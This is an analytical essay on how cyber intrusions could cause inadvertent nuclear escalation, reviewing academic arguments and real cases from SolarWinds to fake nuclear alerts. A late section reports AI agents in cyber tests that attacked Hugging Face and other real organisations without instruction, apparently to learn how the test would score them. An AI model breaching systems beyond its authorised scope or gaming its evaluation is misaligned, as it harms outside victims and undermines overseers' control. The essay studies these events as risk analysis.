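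Misinterpreted warning affects a state that is confident its own forces would survive, as the United States is today. Acton (2018), in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, gives the example of a war in Europe in which American defences are shooting down Russia's conventional missiles. Russia attacks the US early-warning system to help its missiles get through. The same system would help to intercept a small nuclear attack on the United States, so Washington might believe Russia was preparing for one.

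The damage-limitation window could lead Washington to escalate even if it did not expect a nuclear attack. American strategy includes trying to limit the damage of a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before launch and intercepting others in flight. Finding mobile missiles and directing interceptors takes a great deal of surveillance. If China began to degrade that surveillance in a conventional war, US leaders might fear that damage limitation would be impossible by the time the war turned nuclear, and feel they had to act while they still could. China could not easily calm this fear by explaining its motives, because the loss of surveillance would matter even if Washington believed the explanation.

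Acton thinks these pressures could lead directly to nuclear use, but he considers other responses more likely, such as nuclear threats or conventional strikes on anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia or China. Those strikes could escalate a war that both sides had been trying to limit.

Redundancy is the obvious remedy. A country with several satellites, several radars and submarines at sea can lose one radar and still retaliate. Lindsay recommends backup sensors and links with varied designs, so that an attacker cannot use the same technique against all of them. Redundancy does much to ease the fear of being disarmed, provided leaders know that the backups still work. It helps less with the damage-limitation window, because a state needs far more surveillance to hunt mobile missiles than to fire its own. It also costs money and gives the staff more data to process.

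### Espionage, stray malware and the wrong culprit

The victim of a cyber intrusion may be unsure whether it has been attacked at all, whereas a missile strike on a radar leaves little doubt. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes three ways cyber operations could lead a state to conclude wrongly that its nuclear deterrent was under attack.

One path to unintended escalation starts with espionage. A government may spy on an opponent's nuclear command for a defensive reason, to check that nobody is preparing a launch. Malware inside a command network might allow continuous monitoring, which a satellite in low orbit cannot provide. If the defenders find the malware, they need time to work out whether it can only copy data or can also do damage, and in a crisis leaders may have to decide how to respond before the analysts finish. Even proof that the malware only copies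 data would not rule out an attack, because the intruder could use the same weakness to install something destructive until the defenders found and repaired that weakness.

Acton adds that espionage could alarm the victim even if everyone recognised it as espionage. The stolen data might show where mobile missiles are hidden. A victim that finds the malware also learns that some of its defences have failed. By contrast, a missile crew hiding under a camouflage net would normally never learn whether a satellite had seen it.

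Malware can also spread to a system that its makers never meant to touch. A state trying to avoid its opponent's nuclear networks might attack a purely conventional one, but the code might spread further because of a design flaw or a connection the attacker didn't know about. Military planners can estimate the chance that a bomb will miss and hit the building next door, but the spread of malware is much harder to predict. They rarely know all of the target's connections, and they cannot test the program on the real network without risking its discovery.

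Separating nuclear from conventional networks would reduce this risk. Three Russian specialists quoted by Acton, including a former general in the missile forces, argued that their country's strategic command systems are isolated, highly protected and probably not vulnerable to cyberattack, except for the radio links that control satellites, especially warning satellites. But Sergey Rogov, another influential Russian scholar, called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats. Complete separation is also hard to achieve, because every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and these create possible points of contact between the two kinds of network. The argument for relying on separation is therefore stronger for a closed launch-control network than for early warning, which nuclear and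 conventional forces in the United States share by design.

In the last of the three routes, the victim blames the wrong state. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to penetrate American nuclear networks. If the United States found malware there during a confrontation with China, officials might assume it was Chinese, although Russia could have planted it years before. They may not have time during a crisis to trace it carefully. In 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, US officials mistook a hack by teenagers for an Iraqi operation.

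Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, are less worried about misattribution because a crisis narrows the list of suspects, though they accept that a mistake could have severe consequences. But narrowing the list is also how the mistake would happen, because officials would look hardest at the opponent they already face. A better argument for less worry is that leaders who know the attribution is uncertain may hold back. Acton concedes this, but notes that an intrusion might also look like the start of an all-out attack.

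He also describes a false alarm that requires no intrusion. If officials believe their opponent can attack without leaving traces, finding none will not reassure them. If an old component fails, the operators have a reason to suspect hackers, because they might otherwise take the blame. A false missile warning ends when no missiles arrive, but officials have no similar point at which they can rule out a cyberattack.

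The same fear could make weapons less safe long before any crisis. A government might remove the electronic locks on its weapons because hackers could jam them, or allow junior commanders to launch if they lose contact with the capital. Both measures would help ensure that weapons always work when needed, but would weaken the safeguards meant to ensure they are never used by accident or without authorization.

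### The same malware in peacetime and in a crisis

Bayes' rule applies to a suspicious program just as it does to a warning alarm. Suppose analysts find malware whose features are three times as likely if the intruder is preparing an attack as if the intruder is only spying. In peacetime, the analysts might start with a 2% chance that an intruder in this network is preparing an attack. Multiplying the odds of 2:98 by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives 6:98, a probability of about 6%. In a crisis, they might start with a 30% chance. The same evidence then raises the odds from 30:70 to 90:70, a probability of about 56%.

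The code is identical in both cases, but in the crisis the analysts think an attack is more likely than not, mostly because their starting estimate was higher. If the code gave no evidence of its purpose (a ratio of 1), the crisis estimate would still be 30%, five times the peacetime estimate with the suspicious features included. To lower the crisis estimate from 56% to 6%, the analysts would need further evidence that was 21 times as probable under espionage as under attack preparation.

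These numbers are invented, and 56% is the chance that the intruder is preparing to disrupt the network, not the chance of a nuclear strike. A state might prepare to disrupt the network as a precaution, without having decided to attack. Officials could also count the same evidence twice, for instance if they had raised their starting estimate to 30% partly because they had found the malware.

Even a high estimated probability of attack need not lead to a drastic response. If escalating against a spy would be *k* times as harmful as failing to respond to a real attack, a leader who wants to minimise expected harm should escalate only when the probability of attack is above *k*/(*k* + 1). If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, which an estimate of 56% would exceed. If mistaken escalation is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 90%. A secure second-strike capability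 (the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack) makes waiting less harmful and so raises the threshold. Uncertainty about an intruder's purpose is therefore most dangerous for a state that thinks it cannot safely wait.

### A capability that nobody can reveal

Gartzke and Lindsay worry more about intrusions that the victim does not find. A nuclear-armed state loses little by showing its missiles to an opponent, because the opponent still cannot reliably stop them. The display helps both governments see what they would lose in a war. But secret access to a network loses its value once revealed. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched the holes it used within weeks of its discovery.

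A state that has penetrated an opponent's nuclear command cannot use its access as a threat, because a vague claim would look like a bluff and a detailed one would reveal the access. This difficulty, which Gartzke and Lindsay call the cyber commitment problem, means the access does little to prevent a war, though it may help the state win one.

The danger arises in a confrontation when each side expects the other to back down. Suppose the stronger state will back down if it puts the chance of nuclear retaliation above 20%. The weaker state believes its missiles would almost certainly work, assumes its opponent agrees, and expects it to give way. But the stronger state has disabled most of the launch network and puts the chance at 10%, so it stands firm. Both are acting sensibly on what they know, but the weaker state has escalated further than it would have if it had known about the intrusion.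 The stronger state cannot correct the mistake without giving up its advantage.

Gartzke and Lindsay tabulate what might happen in such a crisis, depending on whether an intruder has compromised nuclear command and what the victim notices. The victim can miss a real compromise or perceive one that never happened, so the table includes false alarms.

| What the victim notices | Nuclear command is intact | An intruder has compromised nuclear command |
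|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War is more likely, because the victim is overconfident |
| An intrusion it cannot remove | The opponent may gain from a bluff, or the victim may feel pressure to strike first | The victim may accept a compromise, or feel pressure to strike first |
| An intrusion it believes it has removed | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows, though both sides again agree on the balance of power |

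The middle row is the main point of disagreement with writers who stress the pressure to use weapons or lose them. A victim that discovers its weakness understands the balance of power more accurately and might settle. But the settlement may not last, since the victim can back out after repairing the network.

A crisis between a strong cyber power and a small nuclear state, such as the United States and North Korea, may be the most dangerous kind, because the stronger side has a good chance of getting into the weaker side's command network and the weaker side has little chance of noticing. An ally under another country's nuclear protection might also take risks that it would avoid if it knew its protector's command network had failed.

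Lindsay himself provided much of the best reply three years later. Anyone attacking nuclear command would need the custom engineering and intelligence that almost any cyber operation requires, but would also have to rehearse the attack and predict how the victim's staff would work around a failure. Lindsay expects this to be harder than the Stuxnet attack on a uranium enrichment plant. Acton thinks an attacker could at best hope for a "pause button" that delays a launch, and probably delays some weapons for longer than others. An attacker who is unsure whether the implant will work should not be confident of being able to stand firm.

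This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because the argument requires only that the two sides' estimates differ. A leader whose advisers promise a one-in-three chance of blocking retaliation may still take a harder line than the opponent expects. The argument also assumes that the two sides would agree about the nuclear balance without hacking, and its authors admit this is a strong assumption. They judge the overall risk to be tiny and think that intrusions into nuclear command increase it slightly.

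### The shape of the network

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, thinks the arguments so far overlook how the nuclear command network is built, because they treat it as one thing that an intruder may or may not compromise. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), she describes a network as a set of nodes, such as sensors or command posts, joined by links. If most links run through a few large hubs, the loss of one hub can bring down much of the network. A network of many small nodes with several paths between them, of which the internet is the standard example, can lose many nodes and keep working.

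She combines this difference with the question of whether nuclear and conventional forces share the network, and associates each combination with a different risk:

- *Few hubs, nuclear use only:* deliberate escalation is most likely, because the attacker knows what it would hit and can expect the damage to be widespread and lasting.
- *Few hubs, shared:* inadvertent escalation is most likely, because the hubs are attractive targets in a conventional war.
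- *Many small nodes, shared:* accidental nuclear use is most likely, because the network is too complex for its operators to foresee how a fault will affect it.
- *Many small nodes, nuclear use only:* the network resists cyberattack best, but it is the least efficient and the most expensive.

Following the advice to separate nuclear networks from conventional ones makes it less likely that someone will hit nuclear command while aiming at something else. But it gives a deliberate attacker a clearer target if the separate network still depends on a few hubs. A government that separates its networks would also have to pay for spare nodes.

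The American warning system has parts of both types. Schneider argues that digital technology has given it many overlapping sensors, so an attacker who disabled one would achieve little. But data from those sensors increasingly pass through a few large processing centres that handle nuclear and conventional information together. Hackers might cut a centre's electricity or cooling, but backup generators should limit the effect. Its communication links are hard to reach because hackers often need physical access to a cable or a position within range of a radio signal. Command posts are few because leaders need tight control over who can order a launch. Schneider thinks a cyberattack is least likely to succeed against command posts, but would be most dangerous there if it did.

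Schneider worries most about false data. If an intruder changes some of the information in a processing centre, the centre keeps running, but its operators may stop trusting any of its output. Software that combines data from many sources makes this worse, because the operators cannot easily trace how it reached a result. She thinks such an attack is more feasible than destroying the network and more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use, particularly if fear of hacking has already led a government to put its forces on alert and delegate launch authority.

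The argument is well supported on how networks break down, but its link to nuclear decisions is a set of hypotheses, as she says. Her best example of a state that might strike early is North Korea, which threatens in its 2022 nuclear law to use nuclear weapons pre-emptively if a fatal attack on important strategic targets seems to be on the horizon. The law shows that North Korea fears such an attack, but not that a centralised network caused that fear.

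Uncertainty may also restrain an attacker. A leader who cannot tell whether an attack on a complex network will work has less reason to risk a first strike. Schneider cites research on large datasets of cyber incidents, conventional wars and survey responses in which cyber operations were not associated with more violent crises. She also cites work on uncertainty and restraint, including her own wargame with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer. Possible explanations are that the damage is usually temporary, that hacking provokes less emotion than bombing, and that states depend on some of the same networks as their opponents. Most of this research deals with ordinary cyber operations. It suggests that a stolen file or a brief power cut is unlikely to lead to escalation, but a government that thinks it may lose its nuclear deterrent has much more at stake.

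### Which premises could be tested

Governments can check some of the technical premises. They know which of their systems are shared, and engineers can disconnect parts of a test network to see what still works. Security teams can release harmless code into a replica of a conventional network and see whether it reaches the nuclear side. Engineers can also test Schneider's claims about hubs by removing nodes from a model until orders no longer get through. The results would probably be secret, but they would show a government whether its redundancy and separation exist in practice.

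Researchers could also measure the likelihood ratio in the espionage example. They could give analysts malware from old cases in which the intruder's purpose later became clear, withhold that purpose, and record how often and how quickly the analysts identified attack preparation. If analysts could easily tell spying tools from sabotage tools within hours, Acton's first cyber route would be much less worrying. The test would miss undiscovered operations, which may be the most skilful.

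Researchers can use wargames and surveys to test whether people become more suspicious of the same intrusion during a crisis, and whether doubtful attribution makes them hold back. Acton and colleagues report that few people in Russia or China regard inadvertent escalation as a serious risk. They argue that this makes such escalation more likely, because leaders who do not expect accidents will take fewer precautions and read ambiguous events in the worst light. An opponent of the theory could take this lack of concern as evidence that the danger is exaggerated. Researchers could also interview Russian and Chinese officers about how they would interpret the loss of a radar or the discovery of malware, though the officers may not answer candidly.

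Gartzke and Lindsay's central case is the hardest to test because the victim of an undetected intrusion has nothing to report and the intruder has strong reason to keep it secret. Historians might eventually find in the archives that a government took a harder line in a crisis because it had secretly weakened its opponent's nuclear command. Until then, the lack of known examples is little evidence of how often this has happened.

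## What states did after real intrusions

Several publicly known intrusions into systems near nuclear forces give some evidence of how governments react. Two reached the US agency that looks after nuclear warheads. Others disabled a satellite network at the start of a war, gave Chinese hackers lasting access to American infrastructure, took data from a designer of Russian nuclear missiles, and sent false nuclear warnings to phones in Ukraine and Russia. No government has confirmed that any of these intrusions disrupted a network that carries nuclear orders or military warning of an attack.

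### The US nuclear weapons agency, 2020 and 2025

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the US Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear warheads. It does not command them, so a hacker in its computers would still be far from able to order a launch. Intruders got into its computers twice in five years, both times through commercial software that many other organisations used.

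In 2020 hackers planted malicious code in updates for Orion, SolarWinds' network management software. The security company FireEye exposed the campaign on 13 December. Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021) reports that the hackers infiltrated nine federal agencies and 100 companies. An Energy Department spokeswoman confirmed that they had reached the business networks of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), according to The Hill's *Energy Dept., nuclear agency breached as part of massive cyberattack*. In the Department of Energy's *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020), she said the malware had not affected the agency's essential national security functions. DW reported that this contradicted a Politico story about harm to national security. The department gave this assurance only five days after FireEye's disclosure, while it was still investigating.

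Attribution took longer. On 5 January 2021 the outgoing Trump administration called the operation "likely of Russian origin". On 15 April, four months after the exposure, the Biden administration named Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, and expressed high confidence in that judgement. The same day, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021), the administration expelled ten people from the Russian diplomatic mission, sanctioned six Russian technology companies, and barred American financial institutions from buying new Russian government bonds.

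In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), officials described these measures as "resolute but proportionate" and said that other parts of the response would remain unseen. They said several times that they did not want escalation, and that Biden had proposed a summit to Putin. Russia retaliated by expelling ten American diplomats. The two presidents met in June in Geneva, where Biden said he had given Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits to attack.

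It is impossible to say how much of the American response was for the hack, since the same package punished Russian interference in the 2020 election. A reporter on the call asked why SolarWinds deserved a response at all when the United States also spies. The official first cited the SVR's ability to spy on or potentially disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems. The administration called the campaign espionage but still treated the capacity for disruption as a reason to respond. Acton worries about this ambiguity, though in this case officials had months to consider it and no war was under way.

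The second breach was smaller. Hackers exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and the attack began to affect the Energy Department on 18 July 2025. The department's press secretary confirmed that the NNSA was among the victims and said the department was "minimally impacted", according to Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025). *Microsoft SharePoint vulnerability impacts U.S. nuclear agency systems* (2025) reports that the department told reporters the hackers had reached only a very small number of systems and that it was restoring all of them. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) reports that nobody is known to have taken sensitive or classified information, but its only source for this is one unnamed person.

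Microsoft took only four days to name three Chinese groups that were exploiting the flaw. But it was describing a campaign against hundreds of organisations and was still investigating other hackers, so its statement did not establish who entered the NNSA. *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) nevertheless linked the NNSA breach to the Chinese groups in its headline. Microsoft described one of the three groups only as based in China and later found it spreading ransomware, so even the wider campaign mixed spying with crime. In a crisis with China, a senior official who saw only the headline could believe it much more firmly than the evidence justified.

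After both breaches, officials reassured the public by saying the hackers' access had been limited. After SolarWinds they said the hackers had reached business networks but not the nuclear work, and in 2025 they said the hackers had reached very little. This supports the case for separating networks, because a victim that can show where an intruder stopped has a reason to stay calm. But the victim was the only source for how far the hackers got, and it had a strong incentive to reassure people.

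### A satellite network in Europe and utilities on Guam

The 2022 attack on Viasat did far more visible damage. About an hour before Russian forces invaded Ukraine on 24 February, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that linked customers to KA-SAT, a satellite the American company operated over Europe. The Ukrainian military used the network, as did households and businesses in several other countries. Viasat said the satellite itself was unharmed. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating power under automatic control.

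The attack hurt both military and civilian customers because they shared the KA-SAT network, not because of stray malware of the kind Acton describes. The attackers may not have known or cared that German turbines depended on the network. If a NATO government had routed a nuclear warning link through it, the attack could have cut that too.

The European Union, Britain, the United States and other governments blamed Russia on 10 May, 75 days after the attack. NATO's members did not invoke Article 5. The harm on their territory was modest and probably fell short of an armed attack under the "scale and effects" test. They had also already imposed heavy sanctions and begun sending weapons to Ukraine because of the invasion, so nobody can tell from this case how they would have responded to the same attack in peacetime.

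Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States attributes to the Chinese state, is the clearest public example of prepositioning. Microsoft and the cyber agencies of five countries exposed it in May 2023. Microsoft said the group had been active since mid-2021 and had targeted organisations on Guam, an American island in the western Pacific, and elsewhere in the United States. Microsoft then had only moderate confidence that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

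By February 2024 US agencies had high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure. They had found it in the networks of communications, energy, transport and water companies, and it had been in some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that the evidence fitted attack preparation better than spying, partly because a spy has little to learn from a water utility. The hackers had also behaved in ways that did not fit ordinary espionage, such as working towards the computers that control physical equipment.

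Guam's civilian power and communications are linked to nuclear forces because they serve bases where bombers deploy in rotation, some of them able to carry nuclear weapons. A Chinese planner might want to cut those services to slow an American conventional response in a war over Taiwan. The same blackout would affect any nuclear mission from the island, but it would not threaten the American second-strike capability, which rests mainly on submarines at sea.

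The US government responded with public warnings and a court-approved operation to remove the group's malware from hundreds of American routers. It also complained privately. China has publicly denied responsibility. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had made remarks at a Geneva meeting the previous December that the Americans took as an indirect admission and a warning about Taiwan. If the Americans understood correctly, the access became something like a threat once it was discovered. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that a state cannot reveal such access without losing it, and the United States did remove some of it. But a state that has been in many networks for years might admit to some of its access and leave its opponent unsure how much remains.

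### Ukraine's claims about Russian missile designers

In September 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence agency announced that it had hacked the Moscow Institute of Thermal Technology. The institute's corporation works on the Yars and Topol-M land-based missiles and the submarine-launched Bulava, all of which carry nuclear warheads. It also works on the Iskander-M, which Russia uses against targets in Ukraine, and the Oreshnik, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. According to Censor.NET's *Secrets of Russia’s ballistic missiles and 2,600 suspects* (2026), the Ukrainians obtained information about current and future projects, including satellites for secure military command, and identified 2,648 employees. They promised sanctions against these employees.

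Ukraine had an obvious conventional reason to enter this network, since missiles from the same corporation were hitting its cities. It also gained access to information about the backbone of Russia's nuclear forces. Moscow might find it hard to separate a conventional purpose from a nuclear one, even though the intruder had identified itself and explained its motive. Russia's clause on retaliation probably does not cover copying a designer's files, but stolen details of a missile could still help an opponent find or intercept it.

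Ukrainian hackers have made other claims of this kind. The Insider's *Ukrainian hackers say they obtained classified documents* (2026) reports that a group called Ukrainian Militant published a cache in the same month, including papers on navigation systems for Russia's Borei-A ballistic missile submarines. Militarnyi's *InformNapalm* (2026) reports that hackers took documents about tests of early-warning modules. They released some of this material in 2026 because the operation had stopped being useful for intelligence the year before. The theory of secret access predicts disclosure at that point.

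All these operations copied documents. Ukraine has also claimed at least one disruptive attack. Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s intelligence reveals details of cyber attack on producer of Russian nukes* reports Ukraine's claim that several strategic enterprises in one Russian town lost internet and communications for almost a week. One of them was VNIITF, which develops nuclear warheads. A week without internet would hamper a design bureau, but weapons already with the forces do not depend on it.

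These accounts come from one side in a war, and that side gains from looking capable and embarrassing its enemy. Publishing documents lets outsiders check some of what the hackers took, but not how far they got into a network.

### The false nuclear alerts of November 2026

Late on 1 November 2026, users of Air Alert, a Ukrainian app that warns of missile and drone attacks, received false warnings of radiation, chemical weapons and street fighting in Kyiv. One message announced a nuclear alert and an incoming Oreshnik missile. Cybernews' *Hackers send fake nuclear attack alerts in Ukraine and Russia* reports 122 false alerts in about seven minutes. The app had 6.6 million active users at the start of the year, according to Antoniuk (2026), *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps*. Antoniuk received some of the messages and thought they looked genuine.

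The first alert came at a tense moment, 12 minutes before a local ceasefire around the town of Oleshky was due to expire, and the authorities had been warning of another large Russian strike. Even so, the air force announced at 11:02 p.m. that there was no radiation threat, 15 minutes after the alerts began by the times in CBS News' *Ukraine and Russia's emergency alert apps both hacked*. An air force spokesman said the app had no connection to the military's command systems. Many Ukrainians also follow the air force and independent analysts on Telegram, so they could check the alerts there. Residents told reporters they quickly guessed that the warnings were false, according to Interaksyon's *Hackers hit Ukraine and Russia's emergency apps, send fake nuclear alerts* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

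About three hours later, hackers sent a similar warning through the app of Russia's Emergencies Ministry. It claimed that nuclear warheads were on their way to every region of the country and advised people to hide in their basements. The message was full of swearing, and the "delivery system" it named is a Ukrainian drone for shooting down other drones, as The Insider's *Hackers send nuclear attack alerts to app users in Russia and Ukraine* points out. Russian media reported that the message reached users in 33 regions.

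Officials on both sides stressed that the main warning systems still worked. The Russian ministry called its app a supplementary source and said that sirens, loudspeakers, text messages and broadcasts were unaffected. Ukraine's main systems may have been less separate from its app. ABP Live's *Ukraine Air Raid Alert App Hacked* cites a Ukrainian statement that loudspeakers in the Lviv region also broadcast the radiation signal.

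The Ukrainian air force blamed Russia almost immediately and noted that the alerts were in Russian. The language is poor evidence because many Ukrainians speak Russian, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine and Russia report cyberattacks on emergency apps* (2026) describes a mixture of Russian, Ukrainian and faulty English. A previously unknown group, Hitcore Corp, claimed responsibility through a Russian Telegram channel linked to the security services, but nobody has verified the claim. A Kyiv-based group called DC8044 said it carried out the attack on the Russian app, and a BBC correspondent's source thought that attack might have been retaliation. If so, private hackers retaliated within hours, before anyone had established who was responsible for the first attack.

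Neither government treated the alerts as a step towards nuclear war. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that all Russian government resources were under constant threat of cyberattack and that AI was increasing the threat, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Russia and Ukraine emergency apps hacked with fake nuclear alerts*. The same outlet quotes a Russian user who called the warning nonsense, "but what if it weren't?", and who deleted the app because it was so insecure.

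That reaction points to a real harm. Once people know that hackers can produce an alert, an alert is weaker evidence of an attack (in Bayesian terms, its likelihood ratio falls), and people may ignore a real one. The hackers probably only wanted to frighten or mock the public, but they could have weakened the warning system without damaging its equipment.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | System reached | Dual-use link | Effect | Time to attribution | Public interpretation | Response |
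|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | NNSA business networks, among many others | Commercial software in government and business | Espionage; no reported effect on nuclear work | Four months to name the SVR | Espionage that could have become disruption | Sanctions, expulsions, unseen measures, a summit |
| SharePoint, 2025 | A few Energy Department systems, some at the NNSA | Commercial software in government and business | "Minimal", by the department's account | Four days for the wider campaign; intruder at the NNSA not established | Chinese hacking | Repair |
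| Viasat, 2022 | Modems on a satellite network | Ukrainian military and European civilians | Tens of thousands of modems disabled | 75 days | Part of the invasion | Joint condemnation; no use of Article 5 |
| Volt Typhoon, exposed 2023 | Utilities, transport and communications, including on Guam | Civilian services that military bases need | Lasting access; no major disruption reported | About two years after the start of known activity | Prepositioning for a war over Taiwan | Warnings, removal of malware, private complaints |
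| Moscow Institute of Thermal Technology, 2026 | A missile designer's network | Nuclear and conventional missiles from one corporation | Data theft, by Ukraine's account | None needed; Ukraine announced it | Operation against an arms maker | Ukraine promised sanctions on staff; Russian response unclear |
| False alerts, 2026 | Public warning apps | Civilian apps that warn of military attacks | False nuclear warnings; apps suspended | Ukraine blamed Russia in minutes; culprits unverified | Hoax | Public denials; possible retaliation by hackers |

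The scale of the campaign, the confidence of the attribution and the state of relations between the two countries seem to have affected responses more than the target's connection to nuclear weapons, though six cases are too few to separate these influences. The United States publicly punished one of the two NNSA breaches and only repaired the damage from the other, so the nuclear connection does not explain the differences in response.

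States had time to investigate in nearly every case. The United States took four months to name the SVR, far longer than a president would have after a missile warning. Governments may know the culprit well before they say so, since they also need to agree with allies and protect their sources, so the public dates overstate how long the technical work took. But even the quick Ukrainian denial took 15 minutes, and the air force could issue it only because it had its own way to see that no missile was coming, which hackers had not touched.

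### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In all six cases, the intruders were people who chose their targets, at least broadly. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which software agents broke into or probed outside systems without being told to.

The largest of these intrusions took place on 11–13 July, when agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' records. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another,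 of which about 700 joined the attack. Those agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites (2026, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). None of the disclosed incidents involved a nuclear system.

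Government tests suggest that newer models are more capable of such behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulation runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model.

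Analysts usually infer a government's intentions from what its hackers chose to enter. In the Hugging Face attack, nobody chose the target in a way that would reveal a government's intentions. Yet a victim would see persistent, coordinated and skilful activity, which normally suggests a well-funded state. States also use AI deliberately. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had directed its Claude model against about 30 organisations. A victim could find similar traces whether an agent had followed its orders or strayed from them.

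The earlier example of malware found during a crisis gives a rough idea of the effect. The malware had features three times as likely under attack preparation as under spying, which raised the chance of a planned attack from 30% to 56%. Suppose the analysts now move ten points of their starting estimate from spying to a stray agent, whose traces look just like attack preparation. The weights become 90 for an attack, 60 for spying and 30 for a stray agent, so the chance of a planned attack is 50%. The analysts are a little less sure of hostile intent, but the network is no safer, because a stray agent in a warning system could do as much damage as a hostile one.

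A government whose AI agent had acted outside its instructions would want to say so, but it would struggle to be believed because a government caught in a deliberate attack could offer the same excuse. The agent's records might settle the matter, as they did for METR, but a military would be reluctant to give an opponent a full account of its tools. International law would only partly help. Under the usual rules, a state is responsible for its own agencies even when they exceed their instructions, but generally not for a private company that acts without its direction.

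The companies published a lot about these incidents, and most of the identified victims were American organisations or US government sites. Nobody has yet seen how a government reacts when it finds a rival country's AI agent in a sensitive military network.

### How much the lack of escalation proves

None of these intrusions led to nuclear use, or to any publicly known preparation for it. That counts against the strongest version of the escalation argument, that any hostile access to an organisation connected with nuclear weapons is likely to cause a crisis. It is much weaker evidence about what would follow an intrusion into nuclear command.

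Six cases without serious escalation are too few to show that the risk is low. If each case had carried the same independent probability *p* of serious escalation, the chance of seeing none in six would be (1 − *p*)⁶, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 39%. The six cases therefore cannot rule out a one-in-three risk per case, although few people would think it that high. A hundred similar cases without escalation would bring the limit down to about 3%, but only for intrusions into business networks, modems and phone apps. There are no public cases of a confirmed disruption of core nuclear command, so this calculation cannot put a limit on the risk of escalation from one.

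Secrecy leaves the public record of both intrusions and responses incomplete. Intruders hide their successes, and victims may keep quiet about the breaches that frighten them most. Governments also conceal how they respond. The Biden administration said that parts of its response to SolarWinds would stay secret, so outsiders cannot measure the full extent of that response. A military might have raised its readiness after finding an intruder and never announced it.

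The public cases are also a biased sample. Officials are more willing to confirm a breach when they can add that it reached only business systems. Ukraine publicises its operations because it wants Russians to know about them, and nobody could have hidden the false alerts from millions of phone users. A government would be very unlikely to announce an intrusion that left it unsure whether its missiles would launch. The public record therefore probably looks calmer than the full set of intrusions, though nobody knows by how much.

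Few of the cases involved a crisis between nuclear powers. The NNSA breaches and the discovery of Volt Typhoon came in peacetime, when officials had little reason to expect a nuclear attack. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia was already bombing it, so any military reply to a hack would be hard to distinguish from the rest of the war. The four-day conflict in May 2025 between India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, came closer. Pakistani media claimed that a cyberattack had shut down 70% of India's power grid, which the Indian government denied, but neither side publicly reported an intrusion into nuclear command.

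Restraint by attackers could also explain the record. Governments may stay out of each other's command networks because they fear the consequences, which would suggest that even vague red lines have some effect. Or they may have tried to get in and found the networks too well protected. They may also already be inside and see no reason to disrupt anything before a war. These explanations have very different implications for policy, but the public record so far is consistent with all of them.

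## False alarms and the tasks proposed for AI

Officials had days or months to work out what had happened after most of the known intrusions, but a missile warning leaves them only minutes. Four false alarms between 1960 and 1983 are among the best evidence of how people behave under that pressure. The staff had to decide whether to believe what a machine was showing them, as people who work with AI will have to, although hackers played no part in these alarms and the computers were primitive by today's standards.

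### Four false alarms

On 5 October 1960, displays at North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado indicated a missile attack at the top of the alarm scale. The US Air Force's new warning radar in Greenland, which had begun work a few days earlier, had picked up the moon rising over Norway. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, far longer than one from a missile. The software had no rule for echoes that late, so it placed them at the range of an incoming attack. Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. He was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made an attack that day very unlikely. No warheads arrived, and engineers changed the software to discard echoes from too far away.

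On 9 November 1979, data from a training scenario entered NORAD's live warning computers. Screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a large and realistic Soviet attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him on board. Officers checked with the warning sites and learned that neither satellites nor radars had detected anything. The alarm lasted about six minutes. The Air Force then built a separate test centre to keep exercise data off the live system.

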